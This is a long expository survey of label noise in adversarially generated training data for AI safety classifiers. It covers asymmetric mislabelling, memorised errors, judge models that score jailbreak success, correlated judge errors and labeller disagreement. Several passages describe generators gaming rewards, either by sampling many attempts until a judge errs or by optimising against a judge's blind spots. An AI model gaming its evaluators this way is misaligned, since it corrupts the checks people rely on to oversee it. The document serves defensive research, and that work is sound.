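Angluin and Laird contrast random errors with malicious ones, where an adversary chooses both the example and its label. For most kinds of rule, no learner can reach an error rate of 1% if 1% or more of the examples are malicious. A rewarded generator falls between the two cases. It chooses the text, and in crude loops the label as well, but it is optimized to earn a reward rather than to ruin the classifier.

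### Errors that run one way

Every claimed success is labelled "harmful", so any wrong label among them is on a harmless text. The generator gets no reward for the opposite error, a harmful text labelled harmless, and claimed successes can't add that error to the data.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what happens when the two kinds of error have different rates. Let p be the true chance that a certain kind of text is harmful, a the chance that a harmless text is recorded as harmful, and b the chance of the reverse. The share of these texts recorded as harmful is

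a + (1 − a − b)p.

A classifier trained on the recorded labels, with a threshold of one half, will block this kind of text if that share is above one half. In terms of the true chance, it blocks whenever

p > (1/2 − a) / (1 − a − b).

If a and b are equal, the right-hand side is 1/2, so random flips don't change the threshold. If a is 30% and b is zero, the threshold falls to 0.29.

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments of each of five kinds. The classifier can recognise each kind but can't distinguish between comments of the same kind, and 30% of the harmless comments have the label "harmful".

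| Kind of comment | Really harmful | Recorded as harmful | Decision with true labels | Decision with recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threats | 90% | 93% | Block | Block |
| Veiled threats | 60% | 72% | Block | Block |
| Sarcastic remarks | 40% | 58% | Pass | Block |
| Rough jokes | 30% | 51% | Pass | Block |
| Complaints | 10% | 37% | Pass | Pass |

When trained on the recorded labels instead of the true ones, the classifier wrongly blocks 1,800 harmless comments, up from 500, and misses 100 harmful ones, down from 800. A developer who counted only missed harmful comments would conclude that training had gone very well.

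Of the 5,000 labels, 810 (about 16%) are wrong. If the same share had been flipped at random instead, all five decisions would have stayed the same.

When the error rates are known, the shift is easy to undo. Natarajan and colleagues give the two types of mistake different weights during training, which in this example amounts to raising the threshold on the recorded share from 0.5 to 0.65. An operator who calibrates the classifier to a fixed refusal rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did, can get a similar correction without knowing the error rates. Changing the threshold can correct the shift because the wrong labels raised every kind's score but left the five kinds in the right order.

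Neither remedy works if the errors cluster on one kind of text. Suppose only the rough jokes have wrong labels, and 60% of the harmless jokes are marked harmful. Then 72% of all the rough jokes are labeled harmful, compared with 60% of the veiled threats. Any threshold low enough to block the veiled threats will block the jokes too. A generator that finds one trick that earns reward and repeats it will produce this kind of cluster.

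Some evidence suggests that the labels in real guard data err in the same direction. For *Protect* (2025), a set of safety classifiers for businesses, a "teacher" model relabeled the training data. It changed about 21% of the original labels, and the main effect was to clear items that had been marked as failing, particularly in the text data. These changes don't prove that the original labels were wrong, because a teacher that applied the policy more permissively would produce the same pattern. But *SafeLens* (2026) describes errors in both directions among the automatic labels of a video dataset, including a video of unverified medical claims marked as safe and a video with no sexual content marked as sexual.

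### Where the errors fall

A wrong label on a borderline text reduces the classifier's accuracy less than a wrong label on a clear one. If 51% of readers would call a text harmful and the classifier learns to pass it, its output contradicts 51% of readers instead of 49%. If 95% would call it harmful, the same mistake means contradicting 95% of readers instead of 5%.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, used artificial data to test how much wrong labels harm a classifier. They scattered points from up to ten overlapping classes on a plane, changed some of the labels, and trained a small neural network to recover the true classes. The network remained accurate with random errors until these became very common. Errors far from the true boundaries did the most harm, since they could create a false boundary in the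 middle of a class. They reduced accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were changed.

By this measure, wrong labels on the mild injuries that Redwood's contractors wrote do fairly little harm. The reversed labels from Apple's generator, which included clearly unsafe requests recorded as safe, should do more. But accuracy is a poor guide to what users experience, because the person whose sarcastic remark is removed has been blocked even if the remark was borderline.

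Giving borderline examples extra weight can also make a classifier worse. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), researchers ran a trained guard four times on each prompt in its training data and selected the prompts it labelled correctly two or three times. Reinforcement learning on these difficult prompts improved harm detection on some tasks but lowered the overall score. Doubtful labels near the boundary are one possible reason.

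Unlike random flips, human errors also tend to repeat the same mistake on the same text. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) compared the two kinds of error using tweets in which experts, and later crowd workers, had labelled each word's part of speech. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the expert labels, either at random or with the crowd's actual mistakes, and trained a language model on each version.

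The model's true accuracy stayed high when the errors were random. With the most systematic human errors, where most of the crowd had agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors grew. A random flip has no connection with the text, so the model can't learn a pattern from it. But if many workers mistake the noun "advice" for a verb, the model can learn that mistake as a rule. *Working with Label Errors in NLP* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022), the researchers' summary of the work, reports that models began to reproduce human errors when as few as 5% to 15% of the labels were wrong.

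Na's result can't reassure a developer whose labels come from an adversarial loop, because Na flipped labels without regard to the text. If a generator earns rewards by writing harmless fiction about locksmiths and labelling it harmful, the wrong labels follow a pattern that the classifier can easily learn.

### Memorised errors and attacks

Large neural networks can memorise every label in their training data, including the wrong ones, and still do well on ordinary test data. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a network can be much easier to attack than its test score suggests.

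A network that has memorised a picture of a 4 mislabelled as a 9 will answer "9" for that picture and usually for very similar ones. An attacker who has a correctly labelled 4 nearby only needs to alter it slightly for the network to read it as a 9. In an experiment on a simplified task with two digits, most of the successful attacks lay close to mislabelled pictures. On the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, random label errors sharply raised the error rate under attack, while the error rate on unaltered pictures grew much more slowly.

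Training against attacks offers some protection from wrong labels. In image research, this usually means altering each training picture in the most damaging way within a small limit and teaching the network the original label. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, or about 9,000. An ordinary network learned all of the random labels. A network trained against attacks failed to learn the given labels of 997 training pictures, 994 of which had random labels. It therefore learned nearly all the unchanged labels, but it also learned most of the random ones.

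The researchers also found that this kind of training leaves out correctly labelled examples if they are rare, because an unusual picture of a cat looks much like a mislabelled picture of something else. When training a safety classifier, the first few examples of a new attack would look mislabelled in the same way.

Theorists disagree about how far the danger extends. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that with enough data, any classifier that fits every label, including random errors, is open to attack on at least a quarter of inputs. For MNIST, the theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ pictures, but experiments show the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the way neural networks generalise makes the problem worse than the theorem guarantees. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*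 (2024) likewise finds that fitting noise can make a model very vulnerable even if the true relationship is robust. By contrast, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that simple linear classifiers trained against moderate attacks can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible performance.

Paleka and Sanyal also compared random errors with human ones, and their result looks like the opposite of Chong and colleagues'. They used two sets of small photographs that people had relabelled, with about 9% of the labels wrong in one and 40% in the other. In both, networks that memorised the human errors resisted attacks better than networks that memorised as many random errors. The network trained with 9% human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

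Chong and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered text, while Paleka and Sanyal measured resistance to small alterations of images. In the image data, people mostly mislabelled unusual photographs, which have few similar images for an attacker to start from. The crowd workers who labelled the tweets repeatedly made the same mistakes about common words. The errors in an adversarial loop are probably more like those in the tweets, because the generator is rewarded for repeating any labelling error that works in its favour.

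The image results apply only loosely to text, because they all depend on a distance between examples and text has no convenient measure of distance. The direction of the errors also matters. A classifier that memorises a harmless text as harmful may block similar harmless texts, but this doesn't help an attacker get harmful text through. The opposite error, memorising a harmful text as safe, does help. Claimed successes can't contain that error, but it can enter when a generator asked for safe text writes unsafe text, or when a harmless seed turns into something harmful and keeps its old label.

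### Training on adversarial data alone

Removing doubtful labels can also do harm. Li and Michael measured this with the Adversarial NLI data, in which other people had confirmed the examples that fooled the model. They trained three copies of the same language model, one on about 943,000 ordinary examples, one on 163,000 adversarial ones, and one on both. They tested all three on about 3,100 ordinary examples, each labeled by 100 people, so they knew how divided readers were on each one.

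The three models were about equally accurate, both on examples that people agreed about and on those that divided them, but the model trained only on adversarial data was far more confident. As examples became more ambiguous, its probabilities diverged from the split in people's answers faster than the other models' did. When it gave an answer a probability above 80%, it was right less often than that probability implied, clearly on one of the two test sets and marginally on the other. The model trained on both kinds of data didn't have this problem.

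An accuracy figure wouldn't show this, but the operator of a safety classifier would notice it. If readers split evenly on a comment, a well-calibrated classifier scores it near 0.5, and the operator can send everything between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer. An overconfident classifier might score the same comment 0.95 or 0.05, so it is blocked or passed without anyone looking at it. Moving the threshold doesn't help much, because ambiguous comments have the same scores as clear ones.

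Li and Michael suspect that the agreement filter causes the overconfidence, because a model trained on few ambiguous examples may not learn to make uncertain predictions. They also suggest that the writers may have avoided ambiguous statements from the start to be sure of succeeding, or that the adversarial data may differ from the test data in other ways, although one would then expect accuracy to fall too. Adding ordinary data removed the overconfidence, but the mixed training set contained almost six ordinary examples for every adversarial one, so the result doesn't show how little would be enough.

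### When badly labelled attacks still help

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) found in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* that the generator with the most accurate labels didn't always produce the best training data, so wrong labels aren't the only thing that matters. They started with a classifier trained on ordinary language-inference data and the first round of human attacks from Adversarial NLI, added synthetic attacks from several generators to the training data, and tested the result on all three rounds of human attacks.

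TextFooler swaps individual words for similar ones. Direct imitation trains a language model on the human attacks, then prompts it with a passage and a label to generate more. ICE adds a small classifier that steers each word choice towards the intended label. The researchers judged 100 examples from each generator themselves.

| Synthetic attacks added | Labels correct | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 |
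|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 51% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE | 78% | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Direct imitation had the noisiest labels but still gave a much better defence than TextFooler. Sinha and colleagues conclude that label noise is a poor basis for choosing between generators, though they think it is worth reducing for any one generator.

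The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because with 100 examples each, the margin of error on the difference between 39% and 51% is about 14 percentage points. TextFooler's labels may not have been better. ICE's labels were clearly better, and ICE gave the best defence in the first two rounds and tied for best in the third.

Direct imitation's success is still hard to explain, because an estimated 39% of its labels were correct, which is barely better than guessing among three labels. If the errors were random, its 10,000 examples would be worth only about 70 correctly labelled ones under the three-label version of the noise formula, or a few hundred if the true share of correct labels was at the top of the margin of error. The gain probably came mostly from something other than the correct labels.

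Part of the improvement may come from how it was measured. On rounds 2 and 3, the original classifier scored below the 33% that guessing would give, because the human attackers had looked for statements that such models get wrong. Anything that weakens the classifier's original tendencies will therefore raise its score towards 33%. When the researchers had ICE imitate ordinary examples instead of attacks, the resulting classifier scored between 33.5% and 33.9% on all three rounds. On round 3, that counts as an improvement of four points, though the classifier did about as well as guessing. This effect can't explain scores of 40%, so the classifier must have learned something from the imitated human attacks. Their text may have been useful even where the label was wrong.

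The researchers also tested hate-speech detection, which is closer to a safety classifier's job. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Direct imitation raised the score from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round of attacks it had copied. On the two later rounds, direct imitation made no difference or lowered the score slightly, and ICE raised it by only 0.02. The margins of error were wide, so neither method clearly helped against new attacks.

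Markov and colleagues found instead that synthetic data made OpenAI's content classifier worse when they took the labels from the prompts. They had generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had real ones. They suspect that earlier studies got better results because those studies started with only a handful of labels, while OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled dataset.

The noise formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer has n clean examples and adds 2n more, with 30% of the added labels wrong at random. The combined set has 3n examples and 20% wrong labels, so it is worth 3n × (1 − 0.4)², or about 1.08n clean examples, which is almost no gain from tripling the data. If 40% of the added labels are wrong, the combined set is worth only about 0.65n clean examples, and the developer would do better to leave the new ones out. Adding the examples stops helping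 when about 32% of their labels are wrong.

Now suppose the developer has only 100 clean examples and adds 20,000 with 30% wrong labels. The combined set is about as useful as 3,300 clean examples. The same generator with the same error rate can therefore help a developer who has few clean examples and harm the classifier of one who has many. Errors that follow a pattern should lower the break-even point, because the classifier learns the pattern more firmly from more data of the same kind.

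Generated text can help train a classifier. When OpenAI's researchers had too few real examples of a rare category, they generated more, had them labelled, and saw a clear improvement.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A developer can measure the damage from wrong labels only if the test labels are right. When Chong and colleagues tested their models on data with the same human errors as the training set, accuracy appeared to rise as the errors increased, while true accuracy fell. The models had learned the crowd's mistakes, which were scored as correct because the test labels contained them too. CHILLGuard could have the same problem, because its original training labels and its test labels came from the same model vote.

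Errors in the data used to choose between models can also do harm. In an experiment with film reviews, Chong and colleagues trained 25 versions of a sentiment classifier and picked the one that scored best on a validation set with 5% wrong labels. That version's true accuracy was 94.2%, which ranked it tenth. With a clean validation set, they would have picked the most accurate version, at 95.8%.

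Wrong labels can have a larger effect at the strict settings that operators use. Suppose an operator wants to block no more than 1% of harmless text and sets the threshold using 1,000 test examples labelled harmless. If ten of these are really harmful and the classifier correctly gives them very high scores, they use up all ten allowed false positives. The operator must then raise the threshold until it blocks no other example in the set, and the classifier misses attacks it could have caught. Ten wrong labels in a thousand would hardly change an F1 score, but F1 can differ widely from the detection rate at a strict threshold. Na's guard had an average F1 of about 83 but caught only 44.8% of harmful text when limited to 1% false positives.

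*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safety classifier, tried to correct its measurements by reviewing 1,420 of the classifier's apparent failures against its written policy. The review sorted them into real errors, wrong benchmark labels and cases that the policy left open. Reviewing only failures is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it can't lower the classifier's score, because when the classifier and the benchmark make the same mistake, the example counts as a success and nobody reviews it.

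## Can another model decide the label?

Many developers use a judge model to check whether the generator really fooled the classifier. One objection is that a judge good enough to correct the classifier should replace it.

### The replacement objection

Ziegler and colleagues made a version of this argument about their injury project. Its steps are:

1. A judge model improves the training data only if it correctly labels texts that the classifier gets wrong.
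2. A judge that can do this is a better classifier than the one in use.
3. The developer should therefore deploy the judge, or copy its knowledge into a new classifier.
4. No better model is then left to correct the new classifier.

If the argument is right, an automatic oracle either knows too little to help or should already be working as the filter.

The third step leaves out the cost of running the judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal judge called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. It is too slow and expensive to run on everything, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier picks out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches. A company that can't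 afford this for live traffic might still be able to afford labeling a training set once.

Copying the judge's knowledge into a smaller classifier means training on the judge's labels, so the objection's remedy itself uses the judge as an oracle. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had a guard with 8 billion parameters label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller models to reproduce its answers. They tested all the models on separate data that the guard hadn't labelled. The small models did about as well as the guard on adversarial text, but the guard did better on plainly worded prompts. One small model needed only about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, where large guards take seconds. One small model wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, against 4.8% for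 the guard, a difference of only about six of the 600 harmless prompts in the test.

A judge can also have information that the classifier will never have, such as the record of each action's results in the loop that Shang and colleagues built. A judge that sees the forum comment "You are an enthusiastic writer, and it shows" next to the insult it came from only has to decide whether the change removed the insult. The judge may also know what the generator was trying to write. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) objects that judges detect harm only after a model has produced it. That is a serious drawback in a filter, but it doesn't matter when the judge is labelling training data. The developer couldn't use such a judge to screen requests on any budget, because a real user's message arrives without a seed text or an outcome.

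The judge doesn't have to be more accurate than the classifier to be useful. If each is wrong on a different 10% of texts, they disagree on every text that either gets wrong. The judge can't settle those disagreements, but it can show people which texts to check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) similarly uses a judge's score to decide which responses a person reviews.

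### When the reply fails

A slower judge is not always better. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that a guard that writes out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds per text and had an F1 score of 81.0 on requests, while a guard of the same size that reasons internally took 57 milliseconds and scored 82.8. A much larger judge may also be only slightly better. On the five benchmarks used in *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), the large general model GPT-5.4 averaged 0.815, and a guard with 4 billion parameters averaged 0.809.

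OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its open judge models, which work directly from the policy. A developer with that much good data may already have a better classifier than the judge, in which case relabelling the data with the judge would make the labels worse.

Extra information can mislead a judge as well as help it. A judge that is shown the original insult may label the rewrite an insult even if it no longer contains one. In Apple's experiment, the generator had learned to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, so a judge that relied on the generator's instructions would have accepted the reversed labels.

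The judge also stops being much help once a small classifier matches it on adversarial text, as in the experiment by da Cruz Filho and colleagues. Most of the texts that still fool the classifier will fool the judge too, so another round of the judge's labels won't improve the classifier much. The objection then holds, and progress requires a better judge, more information or people.

### An audit of responses that a judge called harmful

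The reply assumes that the judge is accurate on the texts that matter. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues tested this for judges that decide whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. They used five attack methods on four open models, with 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The StrongREJECT judge scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had called harmful.

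The labellers saw the original request and the response, and rated the response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The ratings measured compliance, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

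Of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, people judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% were harmful. The paper swaps the percentages, printing 78% next to the 1,437 harmful responses. That can't be correct, because the paper also reports that each rating on the scale was rarer than the one below it, which means the top three ratings together make up at most 60%.

The 22% depends on which attacks the researchers chose and how many responses they took from each, so it isn't StrongREJECT's accuracy in ordinary use. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had called safe, so the audit doesn't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

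Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped, because the scores for harmful and harmless responses overlapped too much. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers calculated how often a judge called JailJudge would rank a random harmful response above a random harmless one. The result was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

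This was a harder test than judges usually get, because StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and left responses that looked harmful to at least one model. But an adversarial training loop also selects the texts it sends to the judge, choosing those that a classifier has just misclassified. A judge's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to its accuracy on these.

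Accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that judges found easiest. They suggest using these requests to compare attacks more reliably. A developer can't limit training data in the same way, because users will still send the other kinds of request.

### Correcting a success rate

Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that are right. Schwinn and colleagues correct an attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack. Suppose a judge reports these results for two attacks:

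| Attack | Reported success | Judge's precision | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of attempts per request | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| One careful rewrite per request | 60% | 70% | 42% |

The attack that looked better is actually worse. The researchers found a similar reversal for one model, where the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses that the judge missed. For that, the developer also needs the judge's recall, which is the share of harmful responses that it catches:

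true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

Gao (2026) shows how much recall can matter in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* Gao took 596 model responses from an existing dataset, each labelled by three people, and compared the majority verdicts with those of four judges. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, trained for this task. The other three were small, general chat models given a short instruction asking whether the response complied with the harmful request.

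The published rates imply that people found 270 of the 596 responses harmful, or 45%. We can also use them to calculate the success rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
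| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The precision correction works well for the classifier, which seldom misses harm. It makes the chat models' estimates slightly worse, because they were already too low. Dividing by recall as well brings every row back to 45%, but only because Gao measured recall on these same responses. On new data, finding a few more or fewer harmful responses would considerably change the estimate for a judge like the smaller Qwen model, which found 16 of the 270 here.

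Precision also falls as harmful responses become scarcer, for the same reason that wrong labels make up more of the claimed successes as a classifier improves. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 52 of the 326 harmless responses, or 16%. If it made errors at the same rates on 1,000 responses, only 50 of them harmful, its precision would fall from 83.5% to 24%. The same judge will therefore have much lower precision on a strong target model that rarely gives harmful answers.

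The same classifier was right about 90% of the time in Gao's study but close to chance in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. Gao's responses came from a set built to validate this classifier, and they included the easy cases that StrongREJECT had removed from the other study. Either difference could explain much of the gap. We also can't infer much about larger judges from the chat models' results, especially as Gao didn't tune the instruction. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GPT-4o matched people's verdict on 103 of 132 responses, many of them chosen because automatic judges disagreed on them. The researchers had left out another 108 responses that people considered ambiguous.

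Gao also found changes that could reverse the verdicts of both kinds of judge while leaving the harmful content intact. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes a set of tests for judges and reports that none of the four judges examined was reliable across all four benchmarks.

A corrected rate is useful for comparing attacks or deciding whether a classifier has improved. It doesn't repair training data, because a developer who knows that 30% of the "harmful" labels are right still doesn't know which ones to keep.

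### Sampling past a judge and optimising against it

A generator can get a judge to label a harmless text harmful by trying many times. Suppose a judge wrongly calls one harmless response in 1,000 harmful, and the target model never says anything harmful. A single attempt has a 0.1% chance of being recorded as a success. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one recorded success is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. One of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. It keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful, so it selects for the judge's mistakes even though the judge is equally accurate on every attempt.

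A generator optimised against a judge uses the judge's verdicts to choose what to try next. If the judge mislabels one kind of text, the generator produces more of that kind, and the judge's error rate rises. This appears to have happened with EvoSafety's attacker, whose score kept climbing as its requests lost their purpose. The same can happen with a reward that includes an intent score, if a model supplies that score.

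A second judge with unrelated errors is a good defence against repeated attempts. In the example, 10,000 harmless responses would produce about ten false alarms, and a second judge with the same error rate would be unlikely to repeat even one of them. The second judge can also expose a generator that has optimised against the first, provided the developer never uses its verdicts in the reward. Otherwise, the generator can learn to exploit both judges. The developer has to keep measuring precision on the generator's latest output, because figures from early rounds were measured on a different version of the generator.

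The audit offers stronger evidence for the effect of sampling than for the effect of optimisation. JailJudge's worst result, 48%, was on the attack that uses a judge's feedback in its search. People's ratings of the responses also stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed, so the search wasn't making the responses more harmful. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, and they should have if the attacks were getting steadily better at exploiting the judges.

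Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several responses that the judge calls harmful before concluding that an attack has worked. If each has a 20% chance of being really harmful, independently of the others, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five is. This is a sensible way to measure whether somebody can break a model, but training still needs a correct label for each response.

### Checking old labels with people

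Ferrao and colleagues had six university students check labels in WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guards. The students labelled prompts without seeing the existing labels, and each wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted. The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,275 prompts. The students chose from four labels, ranging from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful", which the researchers reduced to "safe" and "harmful" for the comparison.

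The students' labels matched the existing ones on 72% of prompts. The students changed about 15% of prompts from safe to harmful and about 12% from harmful to safe. Adversarial prompts often hide their purpose behind a story or a role. Of all adversarial prompts, including those originally labelled harmful, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of all other prompts. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the disguises fooled automatic labellers more often than they fooled people.

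The 72% doesn't describe WildGuardMix as a whole, because the researchers selected prompts that were hard to classify. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data, then kept only those remaining prompts whose average predicted chance of harm was between 35% and 65%. Classifiers often give such middling scores when similar training examples have conflicting labels, so the selection probably favoured wrong labels and ambiguous cases. It also excluded harmful prompts that the classifiers scored as clearly safe, which are the kind of text the generator is rewarded for writing.

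The students often disagreed with one another too. On prompts labelled by more than one student, Cohen's kappa was 0.55. If the two labels were about equally common, two students agreed roughly 78% of the time, only slightly more often than they agreed with the existing labels. Much of the 28% disagreement with the existing labels may therefore reflect ambiguity. For example, a prompt asking for an insult for somebody with a hairy back is labelled "Completely Harmful" in AIMS, but many policies would allow it.

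The researchers also tested whether the new labels produced a better classifier. Replacing the old labels, with the same prompts and training method, raised the average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the descriptions of what users wanted raised it to 0.822. The gain from the labels alone is about as large as the margin of error on the paper's other averages, so it is only weak evidence that the students were right more often.

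### Changing old labels with a model

*Protect* used a model to relabel data on a much larger scale. The teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed 10,079 of 48,218 text labels, 9,738 of them from "Failed" to "Passed". The researchers had a more cautious rule for images, which was to keep every original "Failed" label, so 2,104 images that the teacher would have changed to "Passed" presumably stayed "Failed".

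There are some reasons to trust the changes. When the researchers first looked through the data, they found many labels that seemed to depend on keywords and ignore the context, which would produce many false alarms. They also checked samples of the teacher's proposals over several rounds, but they don't report how many they checked or how often they agreed with the teacher.

The finished classifiers' high scores don't show that the teacher's labels are correct. The 48,218 relabelled texts include both the training and test sets, so the scores measure how well each classifier reproduces the teacher's labels. A competing guard loses points wherever it applies a stricter policy than the teacher, even if a customer wants the stricter policy.

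The changes could also have introduced dangerous errors. If the teacher was right about 90% of the texts it cleared, about 970 harmful texts are now labeled "Passed". Unlike the false alarms that a claimed success can add, these errors teach the classifier to let harmful text through.

A blind comparison would give a much better answer. People who know the policy would read a random sample of the texts whose labels the teacher changed, without knowing which label was old and which was new. They would also read some texts whose labels the teacher kept, since it could have missed errors there.

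### When judge and classifier share their mistakes

A judge can be accurate on average and still be a poor check on a particular classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 100 of 1,000 harmful texts and the judge also misses 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will catch about 90 of the texts the classifier missed. If 70 of the mistakes are the same, it will catch only 30. The loop will record the other 70 as failed attacks, because the judge also labels them harmless.

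Suppose the classifier learns to catch those 30. It still misses 7% of harmful texts, but the loop no longer finds any verified successes. A developer who relies on the judge would conclude that the classifier was perfect on this set.

Training tends to increase the overlap between the judge's mistakes and the classifier's. A classifier that learns from the judge's labels also learns the judge's mistakes. A generator rewarded only for verified successes gets no reward for texts that fool both models. It can still be rewarded for harmless texts that the judge wrongly calls harmful, at least until the classifier learns to block them too.

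Using a panel of judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the answer is about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never bring it above 1/ρ, or about 4.8. Ignoring shared errors also made some differences between systems look more certain than they were. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only if the researchers treated the judges as independent.

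It makes sense to choose a judge from a different developer than the classifier's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or basic architecture. Errors also overlap more between accurate models, so replacing a weak judge with a strong one may remove many errors but make the rest harder to detect. Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges that grade work against written criteria, and reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judge with a different design.

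The judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested also shared many errors. One was right on 54% of responses overall but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, it would have scored about 54% on these too. Some of the drop may come from wrong human labels, since when a person mislabels a response, every judge that gets it right is marked wrong. For several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously about the responses but consistently contradicted the human labels.

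High agreement between two judges can also hide disagreement about the harmful texts. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two judges gave the same verdict on 361 of 400 responses, or 90%, but most of those were responses both called safe. Of the 75 responses that at least one judge called unsafe, both called only 36 unsafe. The choice of judge would therefore substantially change which attacks a developer counts as successful.

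Disagreements like these at least show where to look for errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for contradictions between models, but it misses errors that the models share and make consistently. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify mistakes that judges share. For a safety classifier, that set has to include texts that the classifier and the judge both label harmless, because an attack that fools both will be among them.

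## What is the true label when competent people disagree?

Trusted examples can expose a judge's mistakes only if each example has a right answer. In an ambiguous case, the developer has to decide what makes an answer right, and that depends on what the classifier is for. The label should be the company's ruling on the text if the classifier enforces a company's rules, but it should record how many readers object if the classifier predicts how readers will react.

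### Two views of disagreement

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named these two approaches. In prescriptive labelling, labellers apply one written definition, whatever they think of it. In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinions, and the developer keeps every answer.

The argument for prescriptive labelling is that a platform uses its classifier to enforce rules, and it should treat two people who post the same remark the same way. If labellers disagree about the remark, either somebody has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the platform can fix both problems. Outsiders can also read a published rule and object to it. The best objection to prescriptive labelling is that no rule covers every text. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak, and labellers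 fill whatever gaps remain with their own opinions. Rule-writers may also overlook the views of the people a text targets.

Supporters of descriptive labelling argue that whether a remark is hateful depends partly on how people take it. If 30 readers in 100 find it hateful, the label "not hateful" hides their view and makes the remark indistinguishable from one that nobody finds hateful. But a filter still has to block the remark or pass it. Representing a population also takes dozens or even hundreds of labellers per text, and without a right answer it is hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless label.

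Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
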